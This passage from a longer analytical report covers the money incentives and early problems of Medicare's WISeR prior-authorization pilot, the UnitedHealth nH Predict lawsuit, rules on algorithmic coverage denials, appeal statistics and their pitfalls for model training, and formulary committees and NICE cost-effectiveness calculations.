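If the company refuses a request that it should have approved, it keeps its payment unless a resubmission or an appeal reverses the refusal. If the probability of reversal is r, the wrong refusal earns the company (1 − r) × $475 on average, while an approval would have earned it nothing. That average is $380 when r is 20% and $95 when r is 80%.

A reversal only takes back the payment, so the risk of one can shrink the gain from a wrong refusal but can't turn it into a loss. Any loss has to come from the extra work or from penalties. If C is the average extra cost of refusing, including repeat reviews, and P is the average penalty from audits, a wrong refusal loses money only when

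C + P > (1 − r) × $475

The companies' costs are not public, so the figures here are invented. The example assumes that a clinician's sign-off adds $30 to the cost of a refusal, that handling a challenge from the doctor costs $100, and that 90% of challenges to wrong refusals succeed. It also assumes that each doctor challenges at most once. The result then depends mainly on how many doctors challenge.

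| Wrong refusals challenged | Reversed (r) | Average payment kept | Average extra cost (C) | Net gain before audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | $432.25 | $40 | $392.25 |
| 50% | 45% | $261.25 | $80 | $181.25 |
| 90% | 81% | $90.25 | $120 | −$29.75 |

In this example, challenges are enough to deter wrong refusals only if doctors contest more than about 84% of them. If doctors contest half, audits have to make up the remaining $181.25 per wrong refusal. If audits catch one wrong refusal in 50, the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed $9,000.

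The safeguards are also weakest for expensive treatments, unless doctors fight harder for them or auditors look at them more closely. With a benchmark of $400, the company earns $95 for a lasting refusal and loses about $28 on each wrong refusal if doctors contest half of them. With a benchmark of $20,000, it earns $4,750 for a lasting refusal. Even if every doctor challenged once, the company would keep an average of $475 per wrong refusal and spend $130, for a gain of $345.

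CMS argues that companies have a reason to decide correctly the first time, because they bear the cost of every resubmission and can earn only one payment. This is true when the doctor keeps resubmitting. But once a resubmission arrives, the company keeps a $475 payment only if it refuses the request again. The cost of handling resubmissions may also become less of a deterrent as better software makes reviews cheaper, although a clinician must still confirm each medical refusal. Patients of doctors with little time for paperwork are the most exposed, because their refused requests are the least likely to be resubmitted.

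The quality multiplier adds little deterrence. A company that falls from the top band to the bottom one can make up the lost income with about 11% more lasting refusals. Because the multiplier moves in steps, a company whose score drops from 84 to 60 loses nothing. However, CMS can demand a corrective plan, withhold payments or end a company's participation. Even a small chance of losing its place could deter a company that expects to earn millions of dollars over several years, if it believes CMS would act.

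The exemption rule also gives companies a financial incentive. A company refuses one request in ten from a doctor who just meets the 90% approval threshold, so ten reviews bring in at most $475. The company saves money by exempting the doctor if a review costs more than $47.50 on average, but earns more by keeping the doctor's approval rate below 90% if a review costs less.

The companies may still approve requests they believe are justified, since their clinicians have licences to protect and the companies want to keep this contract and win others. The payment also gives them a reason to look hard for real waste, which a flat fee per review would not. Medicare could reduce the bias towards refusal by paying a flat fee plus a bonus for decisions, whether approvals or refusals, that independent auditors confirm. That would make the audits more expensive, because auditors would have to read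 enough cases to measure accuracy well.

### The first months

Much of what is publicly known about the companies' conduct comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group critical of the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that CMS handed over, including contracts, internal status reports and complaints from doctors and other providers.

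Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix Health, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved. The pay incentive could explain these figures, but so could proper reviewing. Medicare picked these services because it suspected that doctors overuse them, and doctors who are new to the process will omit information from their requests. To distinguish between these explanations, an independent reviewer would have to read a sample of the refused requests and track what happened to any that were resubmitted.

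About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and said that it would approve every request until the software was ready. It called this "the only path available" because CMS had chosen not to delay the start. The payment incentive can't explain this decision, since Innovaccer earns nothing from requests it approves.

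The companies also often missed the three-day limit, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Such delays left some patients in pain, according to comments that providers sent in about Innovaccer in March. One provider described watching three patients cry at the bedside while they waited to hear about a procedure for spinal fractures. People with bad experiences are more likely to fill in a feedback form, so the comments can't show how common such cases were. Tahir (2026) also reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients found the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape.

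CMS noticed the problems early. Between January and March, it wrote to four of the six companies, and EFF obtained the letters and published them in October. Hanson describes what they say:

| Company | State | CMS's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients, as of 27 February |
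| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extension to 5 February |

Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter, which joined about a month after the others, blamed its compressed start and said its problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. The released records contain no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer. CMS threatened Innovaccer with one of the stronger penalties, withholding its payments, if the company missed the deadlines for its corrective plan.

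Most of these complaints concern delay and disorganisation, which the pay formula doesn't reward. A company earns nothing from a request until it decides it, and slow decisions lower its quality score. The backlogs therefore look more like the result of a rushed launch than a way of making money. CMS's question about Virtix's pattern of refusals is more relevant to the incentive problem, but the letter doesn't show that the refusals were wrong.

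Hospitals in Washington reported similar delays in an April survey by the state's hospital association, which covered 16 hospitals in three hospital systems, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*. Patients used to have certain procedures within about two weeks, but approval alone now took four to eight weeks, and hospitals had added staff to handle the paperwork. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the pilot, published the results. The hospitals also have a stake, because they lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, but a wait of several weeks is easy to check against their records.

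Cohen and Guariglia (2026) conclude in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* that the law should set stronger limits on governments' use of automated decisions. Such limits would address how the software is used, but an insurer or agency could create the same incentive by paying human reviewers under the same formula.

### The fall in treatment

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in *JAMA* in October 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, a large database of electronic health records, to compare the six states with the rest of the country from two years before the launch to six months after it. Relative to the trend elsewhere, epidural steroid injections fell by 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate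 drop in use*.

Neprash and Barnett also looked at services that CMS had planned to include in the pilot but never did. If something else had been reducing this kind of care in the six states, these services should have fallen too. Levin-Scherz gives the raw changes from the study:

| Services | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% |
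| Planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% |

The services in the last row did not change significantly, which supports the view that prior authorization caused the fall in the others. But they moved in the same direction, with a gap of 7 percentage points between the two groups of states. This may be chance. If it isn't, something besides WISeR explains part of the fall in the targeted services, but probably not all of it, because the gaps there are 21 and 18 points.

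The University of Minnesota says the study compared patients in traditional Medicare, but Levin-Scherz says the counts were not limited to people on Medicare. If he is right, the effect on Medicare patients was probably larger than the headline figures, because WISeR applies only to them.

The drop in epidural injections also shrank, from about 21% in the first three months to about 9% in the next three. The drop in the other services shrank less, from 21% to 18%. Doctors may have learned what the reviewers required, or the companies may have fixed their early problems. Some patients may also have had their injections later rather than not at all. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett wonders whether what might be "relatively little change in who gets care" justifies the extra work.

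Neprash says the key unanswered question is whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Doctors might have dropped the requests they could least justify, as Medicare wants, or the ones that involved the most paperwork, whatever the patient's need. Either would produce the same fall. To tell which happened, researchers would have to follow the patients who went without treatment and see whether they had more pain, took more painkillers or had surgery.

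The study doesn't test the pay formula either, because all six states use it. The earlier schemes suggest that prior authorization can reduce spending without giving reviewers a share of the savings. Some of the fall may also come from requests that doctors never made, which earn the companies nothing. Results for each state would help explain the fall. If Innovaccer approved everything at first, as it said it would, any early fall in Ohio must have come from delays, paperwork or doctors' expectations rather than refusals.

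### The dispute in Congress

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that CMS had launched WISeR without first sending Congress the notice that announced the pilot. The law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, so that Congress can cancel them. The health department argued that the notice was only guidance, but GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) rejects this because the notice substantially affects the rights and obligations of doctors and patients.

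GAO also said the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the companies. In the pilot, a company with money at stake decides whether a patient's records satisfy the coverage rules, though CMS is right that it has not changed them. GAO ruled on the procedure and did not consider whether the companies' decisions were medically sound.

The finding gave opponents a way to force a vote on repeal. In July, the Senate defeated the attempt 46 to 50 along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Some Republicans had doubts too. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything like it in traditional Medicare. *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization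 pilot* (Olsen, 2026) links that step to concern about delayed care. The bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

In April, CMS delayed adding two services, deep brain stimulation and a procedure for spinal stenosis, to allow more time to prepare, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. But it has said that it may add companies, regions and services in later years. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possible additions. A wrong refusal or a delay of several weeks could do much more harm with these services than with a back injection.

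As of early December 2026, the WISeR pilot is still running. The temporary spending law expires on 11 December, and opponents could try to block the pilot's funding in its replacement. A House Democratic task force has recommended ending the pilot, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, although the president could veto a repeal.

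## Insurers' denial algorithms and the rules that govern them

The lawsuit *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* has revealed more about nH Predict, one insurer's software in Medicare Advantage, than is known about the software in WISeR. nH Predict estimates how long an older patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. Medicare Advantage insurers receive a largely fixed payment for each member, so they keep what they don't spend on care.

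### A predicted length of stay

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that began managing post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019. UnitedHealth bought it the following year. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. It also estimates how much function the patient will regain and how much help they will need afterwards, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

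An estimate like this can help a family arrange home care in time, but even an accurate estimate for a group can be a poor limit on coverage for individual patients. Suppose 100 similar patients need a median of 17 days. About half need longer, so a rule that ended coverage on day 17 would cut off their coverage too soon even though the prediction was right. Past length of stay is also a proxy for the care a patient needs. Some past stays may have ended because an insurer stopped paying, and a model trained on them would count those patients as having needed no more care.

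Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. (Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.)

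The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth treated the prediction as a limit, setting targets to keep stays within 1% of the projected days and disciplining or firing employees who deviated. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. A target for the average of many stays would leave more room for exceptions than a target for each stay. The plaintiffs also say employees refused to show patients and doctors the software's reports, calling them proprietary.

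UnitedHealth denies all this. It says care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, use nH Predict as a planning aid and can approve care but not refuse it. If they can't tell whether a stay still qualifies, they pass the case to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the software. The company also says that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using the tool for requests to enter a facility.

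Even by the company's account, the software could affect how long a patient stays. Coordinators use it to help set the date of the next review, though they make the final decision. If the software underestimates a patient's stay, a physician may be able to end coverage sooner.

### What the court has and has not decided

In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court therefore has to decide who or what made the decisions, not whether Lokken needed more care.

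The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on nH Predict's development goals, on whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and on the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. UnitedHealth must also produce records of coordinators' pay, performance reviews and discipline, which could confirm or refute the alleged 1% target. It does not have to disclose the source code, the data or the rules behind the predictions. The court left open whether nH Predict decides coverage.

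The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' case, but the increase can't be attributed to the software alone, because a new company, staff and procedures arrived with it.

The plaintiffs want compensation for premiums they say were too high for the service they received, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026). On 1 September, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The court also extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told the parties to propose new dates for later steps (U.S. District Court for the District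 of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The earlier timetable, set in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to certify a class, and the case would have been ready for trial in December 2027.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, again denies the main allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class. None of these rulings finds that nH Predict wrongly ended anyone's care.

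### Rules that reserve refusals for people

In 2023, the federal government tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage, effective for coverage in 2024. Insurers may not use prior authorization to impose stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare does, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They must also judge medical necessity from the individual patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes.

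In February 2024, Medicare explained how its coverage rules apply to software. An insurer may use an algorithm to help make a decision but remains responsible for following the rules. For post-acute care, the insurer may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer qualify. The guidance prohibits using nH Predict in the way the plaintiffs allege but permits the use UnitedHealth describes.

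UnitedHealth Group (2025) quoted the guidance in a letter asking the judge to reconsider the surviving claims. It argued that the court would have to assess the company's compliance with Medicare's rules, a task federal law leaves to Medicare. The judge refused. If he had accepted the argument, patients would have had to rely on individual appeals and on Medicare to enforce the rule. Medicare had also proposed further safeguards against discrimination by insurers' AI but left them out of its final rule in April 2025.

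California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further for the insurers it covers. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a physician or another qualified clinician may decide whether care is medically necessary. The software must consider the patient's own records and may not base its output solely on group data. State regulators may inspect the software.

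Other states have passed similar laws with different wording. Nebraska bars AI from being the sole basis for a refusal. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal and use independent judgment. Texas forbids using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". A clinician who glances at a recommendation and signs it might satisfy Nebraska's wording but would have trouble satisfying Arizona's.

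None of these state laws would have settled Lokken's case, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Most also can't regulate employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, and those employers cover a large part of the working population.

The laws generally let software approve a request without a clinician but require a clinician to refuse one. This favours patients over payers, since an insurer has to pay for a clinician's time before it can save money by refusing. The difference makes sense if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. That is usually true for the patient concerned, though the insurer's other members pay for wrong approvals.

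Laws that require a clinician to review AI refusals of care may not change much. Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?* cites an industry survey in which every responding insurer said it did not use AI to refuse care on medical grounds without a clinician's review. If that is accurate, insurers were already doing the main thing these laws require. Yet 61% of physicians in a 2025 American Medical Association survey worried that AI would increase refusals.

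### What a clinician's signature adds

A clinician can correct the software only if they spend time on the case and are willing to disagree. Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx, which the plaintiffs say let its doctors refuse claims in batches. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

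Cigna says that PxDx is a simple matching tool, not AI, and that it checks common, inexpensive procedures after patients have received them. A doctor may not need long to confirm that a billing code doesn't match a diagnosis. But nobody can read a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, so a signature that fast isn't evidence that anyone considered the individual patient.

Giving insurance reviewers more time would not guarantee independent judgment. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Insurance reviewers work from written records and may behave differently, but their employers also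 save money when they agree with a refusal.

A high rate of agreement between reviewers and software does not establish that the software works, although an insurer could cite it as evidence. Suppose reviewers confirm 980 of 1,000 recommended refusals, an agreement rate of 98%. If only 20 of the recommendations were wrong, the reviewers may have caught them all, but if 200 were wrong, they missed at least 180.

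An insurer could test its reviewers by mixing into their workload some cases that independent physicians had already judged to qualify, and counting how many they refused. It could also hide the software's recommendation from a random half of reviewers and compare the two groups' decisions. SB 1120 and similar laws require a qualified reviewer but don't require either test.

### Refusals and appeals

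Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. KFF's analysis also gives figures by insurer, which readers can use to calculate denials per 100 members.

| Insurer | Requests per member | Share refused | Refusals per 100 members |
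|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth's refusal rate was three times Elevance's, but its members faced about the same number of refusals. An insurer that requires approval for many routine services will have a low refusal rate. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how strict an insurer is unless one also knows which services need approval.

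Refusals are much more common for expensive care after a hospital stay. In June 2026, the health department's inspector general published two reports on requests made to 19 large insurers in June 2024. The table combines figures reported by KFF, the American Hospital Association (AHA) and PALTmed (2026), an association for long-term care clinicians.

| Type of facility | Requests refused | Appeals that succeeded |
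|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 95% |

UnitedHealth refused 71% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 66% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to MedCity News (2026). The company says it does not use nH Predict for either type of facility, and the court accepted this when it limited the documents UnitedHealth had to produce. CVS Health refused 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals. Insurers can evidently refuse most requests for a service without this algorithm, so banning it might change little.

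The plaintiffs' best-known figure is a "90% error rate" for nH Predict, which they infer from their claim that more than 90% of refusals are reversed on appeal. That rate would cover only the refusals that were appealed, and the error rate among the rest could be higher or lower. They also say that only about 0.2% of members appeal, which Potter repeats. That number comes from a KFF study of individual plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, which are a different market. The Medicare Advantage figure is 11.5%, more than 50 times higher, but it covers requests for approval, while the named plaintiffs are contesting decisions to end a stay already under way.

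### One thousand refusals

At the 2024 rates, 1,000 refusals lead to 115 appeals, of which 93 succeed and 22 fail. Nobody contests the other 885. Suppose for simplicity that every appeal is decided correctly. The number of wrong refusals could then be anything from 93, if every uncontested refusal was right, to 978, if all 885 were wrong. The table shows three possibilities in between.

| Wrong refusals | Share of wrong refusals appealed | Share of correct refusals appealed | Wrong refusals never appealed |
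|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 72% | 2.5% | 37 |
| 300 | 31% | 3.1% | 207 |
| 807 | 11.5% | 11.4% | 714 |

All three rows produce the same 115 appeals and 93 reversals. Concluding that about 81% of all refusals are wrong means assuming, as in the last row, that people contest correct refusals as readily as wrong ones. That is unlikely, because a doctor with a weak case has less reason to spend an hour on an appeal.

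The first row comes from a 2022 report for which the inspector general's reviewers read a sample of refusals, whether or not anyone had appealed, and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample came from a single week in 2019, and insurers' practices may have changed since. Figures based on appeals measure something slightly different. KFF points out that an appeal may succeed because the doctor supplies a missing document, in which case the first refusal may have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had.

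In skilled nursing, patients and doctors appealed only 18% of denials, but 95% of those appeals succeeded. The AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general's warning that the reversal rate "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed".

The missing appeals also cause a problem if a developer trains software on appeal outcomes. Suppose an insurer wants a model that warns it when a refusal is likely to be wrong, and the insurer labels each past refusal "wrong" if an appeal reversed it and "right" otherwise. In the middle row of the table, 207 of the 300 wrong refusals would be labeled "right".

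These mistakes would affect some patients more than others. Suppose 500 of the refusals went to patients with relatives who can handle paperwork and 500 to patients who live alone, and that 150 refusals in each group were wrong. The first group appeals half of its wrong refusals and the second appeals 12%.

| Patients | Refusals | Truly wrong | Reversed on appeal | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
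| With relatives to help | 500 | 150 (30%) | 75 | 15% |
| Living alone | 500 | 150 (30%) | 18 | 3.6% |

A model trained on these labels would rate refusals of people who live alone as about a quarter as likely to be reversed, even though both groups received the same number of wrong refusals. It could learn this without any record of who lives alone, if age, address or past use of care indicated it. An insurer that used the model to avoid reversals would refuse more requests from the people least able to object. The care-management score, which used cost as a measure of need, misrepresented the needs of Black patients for a similar reason.

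A model trained only on the 115 appealed cases would greatly overestimate the error rate, because about 81% of those refusals were wrong, compared with 30% of all 1,000 in this example. Better statistical methods could not determine which uncontested refusals were wrong without assumptions about why people appeal. The insurer could instead pay independent physicians to review a random sample of uncontested refusals. If 207 of the 885 were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain about 23 wrong refusals. Comparing small groups of patients would require a much larger sample.

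Errors alone are also unlikely to explain the variation in appeal rates in the real data. Members of CVS Health's plans and their doctors appealed 19.9% of refusals, while those in Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6%. Kaiser mostly runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may settle disagreements before anyone files an appeal. A model trained on both companies' appeals could treat that difference in organisation as a difference in the accuracy of their refusals.

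### What regulators of clinical software judge

The laws on refusals mostly regulate who makes a decision. The FDA regulates the software itself, but only if it counts as a medical device. Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision support software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must display or analyse medical information, support a professional's decision about a patient's care, and let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that gives recommendations to patients doesn't qualify, although some of it escapes regulation on other grounds.

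In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software offering a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, would generally be a device. The agency relaxed this in January 2026, saying it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore have to judge, at least at first, whether a case has only one appropriate option. For the man with back pain in the proposal for value labels, a hospital's developer could decide that only a scan is appropriate, while an insurer's developer could decide that only waiting is.

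Tools like nH Predict mostly fall outside FDA device regulation. Congress defined devices to exclude administrative software for health care facilities, including software that determines eligibility for benefits or predicts future use of care from past claims. An insurer is not a facility, but its coverage software is also unlikely to be a device unless the maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Software that predicts a patient's recovery could need FDA review if a company sold it to guide therapy, yet need none if an insurer used it to schedule coverage reviews.

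Since January 2025, federal rules have required makers of certified health record systems to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's intended use, training data, tests of validity and fairness, and who funded its development. The funding disclosure might have prompted questions about an alert like Practice Fusion's, if the rule had existed then and covered it. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements, which it calls "model cards", to reduce the burden on developers. Even the full requirements don't make developers report whether a tool favors patients or payers when the two disagree.

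A separate rule under the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients' care. Since May 2025, hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funds have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The general ban would have covered the care-management score, but a search for tools that use race would have missed it.

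The European Union regulates more of this software in advance. Its medical device law has no exemption like the American one for software whose reasoning a doctor can check, and most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an assessment by an outside body. The AI Act adds duties for such devices on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and it requires developers to design for the risk that people will trust the output too readily. It applies similar duties to AI that public authorities use to decide eligibility for health services, and to AI that prices health insurance. A private insurer's software for refusing claims falls into neither category unless the insurer is acting for a public authority. These duties were to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU has since moved to postpone them.

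European data protection law restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally makes the final decision. By the same reasoning, an insurer might not escape the restriction by having a clinician sign whatever the software recommends. The case concerned credit, though, and how it applies to an insurer's refusal to cover treatment would depend on how much the software's output influenced the reviewer.

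### Cost and patients' preferences

The FDA assesses whether a device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, and European device law sets a similar test. Neither test covers whether the benefit is worth the price. Medicare Advantage insurers are supposed to apply Medicare's coverage rules, which generally don't set a price limit on a useful treatment either. But the insurers have budgets, so cost still indirectly affects which services they require approval for, how often they review a stay and how much paperwork they demand. Britain's NICE and hospital formulary committees can discuss cost openly, but an American reviewer who refuses a nursing home stay has to give a medical reason, even if the insurer chose to review the stay because it was expensive.

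Patients' preferences play a small part in device regulation. In 2015, the FDA approved an implant that reduces appetite, although patients in the main trial lost less weight than the trial's target. The agency considered a survey showing that some patients would accept the implant's risks for the weight loss they could expect. Companies can submit such evidence, but the FDA does not generally require it.

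Such a survey can justify selling a product that some patients want, because the others can decline it. It is less useful for justifying a fixed threshold inside software. The FDA could check how many cancers a biopsy tool finds at a 10% threshold and how many unnecessary biopsies it causes, and reasonably conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks for patients as a group. But a man who would accept a biopsy only at 20% would still get a recommendation based on someone else's threshold.

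## Formulary committees and NICE

Hospitals and payers also set general rules about drugs, knowing that some patients will not fit them. A formulary lists the drugs that a hospital or payer will supply or pay for, and under what conditions. In the United States, a pharmacy and therapeutics committee usually decides what goes on the list. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund. NICE can openly reject a drug for costing too much relative to its benefit.

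### Inside a formulary committee

Practising doctors and pharmacists make up most of a formulary committee, and patients rarely have a seat. In a hospital, the process often starts when a staff doctor asks for a new drug. A pharmacist then summarises the trials, side effects, price and existing alternatives for the members. An insurer's committee works similarly, except that the manufacturer supplies a dossier of trial results and economic models. The insurer's pharmacists check the dossier against published research, because the manufacturer chose what to include. The members then vote to list the drug, reject it or list it with conditions.

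Some formulary committee members have ties to drug companies. For insurance sold under the Affordable Care Act, federal rules bar members from voting where they have a conflict of interest and require at least 20% of members to have no conflict with the insurer or any drug maker. In 2013, the US health department's inspector general found that many Medicare drug plans let committee members judge their own conflicts.

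Each listed drug goes into a tier that determines the patient's share of the price. A patient might pay $10 for a generic, $50 for a preferred brand and 30% of the price of a specialist drug. The insurer may also require step therapy, which means covering an expensive drug only after a cheaper one has failed. In many large plans, a separate business group sets the tiers after the committee has judged the drugs medically acceptable. Manufacturers pay confidential rebates for a better tier. These rebates are legal and lower the insurer's costs, but they can steer patients toward one of two acceptable drugs for reasons that neither patient nor doctor can see.

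Insurers' step therapy requirements are often stricter than medical guidelines. In a 2021 paper in *Health Affairs*, Kelly Lenahan and colleagues found that large commercial insurers required step therapy in about 39% of their drug coverage policies. The researchers compared the requirements for ten diseases with medical guidelines and found that about a third of the requirements were stricter and over half were consistent.

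### Exceptions for patients who don't fit

A health plan may require people with rheumatoid arthritis to try methotrexate before it covers a more expensive drug, a rule known as step therapy. This is reasonable for most of them, but not for a woman who is trying to get pregnant, because methotrexate can harm a foetus. Her doctor can ask for an exception by explaining why the cheaper drug has failed or would be unsafe. Plans sold under the Affordable Care Act must answer within 72 hours, or 24 if the case is urgent, and she can appeal a refusal to an outside reviewer. Many states also require insurers to waive step therapy in some cases, such as when a patient is already stable on the expensive drug.

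There is little public data on how well this works. The inspector general reported in 2019 that Medicare drug plans had reversed 73% of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed in 2017. As with insurers' other refusals, nobody checked the ones that weren't appealed. A federal rule required many insurers to publish their refusal rates starting in 2026, but it did not cover drugs.

Some patients who need an exception probably never ask. In a 2009 paper, Tami Mark and colleagues studied employers that introduced step therapy for blood pressure drugs. Drug spending fell at first, but members later used more hospital and emergency care than members of plans without step therapy. This could be because some patients gave up at the pharmacy. However, the employers chose whether to adopt the policy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

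Exception requests can also help a committee improve its rule. If most rheumatologists ask to skip the same first step, the committee has a reason to drop it.

### What NICE calculates

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year at a utility of 0.5 counts as half a QALY. NICE then compares the new treatment with existing care by calculating the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER):

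ICER = (extra cost) / (extra QALYs)

Here is an invented appraisal of a cancer drug. With chemotherapy, patients live on average for half a year before the cancer progresses, at a utility of 0.7, and for one more year afterwards, at 0.5. That makes 0.5 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.85 QALYs. With the new drug they live for one year before progression and 1.3 years afterwards, which makes 1 × 0.7 + 1.3 × 0.5 = 1.35 QALYs. The drug adds 0.5 QALYs and £20,000 in costs, so its ICER is £40,000 per QALY. (Real appraisals also discount future costs and benefits.)

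NICE gives extra weight to benefits for people with severe diseases. It calculates how many QALYs patients lose to the disease under existing care, both as a number and as a share of what they could expect without the disease. The weight is 1.2 for a loss of at least 12 QALYs or 85%, and 1.7 for a loss of at least 18 QALYs or 95%. If the patients in the example would have had 15 QALYs without cancer, they lose 14.15, or about 94%. Their weight is 1.2, which raises the drug's benefit from 0.5 QALYs to 0.6 and lowers the ICER to £33,333.

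The result depends heavily on assumptions about the years after the trial ends, as the table shows.

| Assumption changed | Extra QALYs | With severity weight | Cost per weighted QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 | £33,333 |
| New drug's survival after progression is 0.2 years shorter | 0.40 | 0.48 | £41,667 |
| Utility after progression is 0.45 instead of 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.582 | £34,364 |
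| Company cuts the price by £2,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | £30,000 |
| Chemotherapy patients get 0.1 fewer QALYs, so the weight is 1.7; drug's benefit unchanged | 0.50 | 0.85 | £23,529 |

In the last row, a change equal to about five weeks of healthy life moves the disease into the highest severity band, which makes the same benefit look far cheaper.

### The threshold and who sets it

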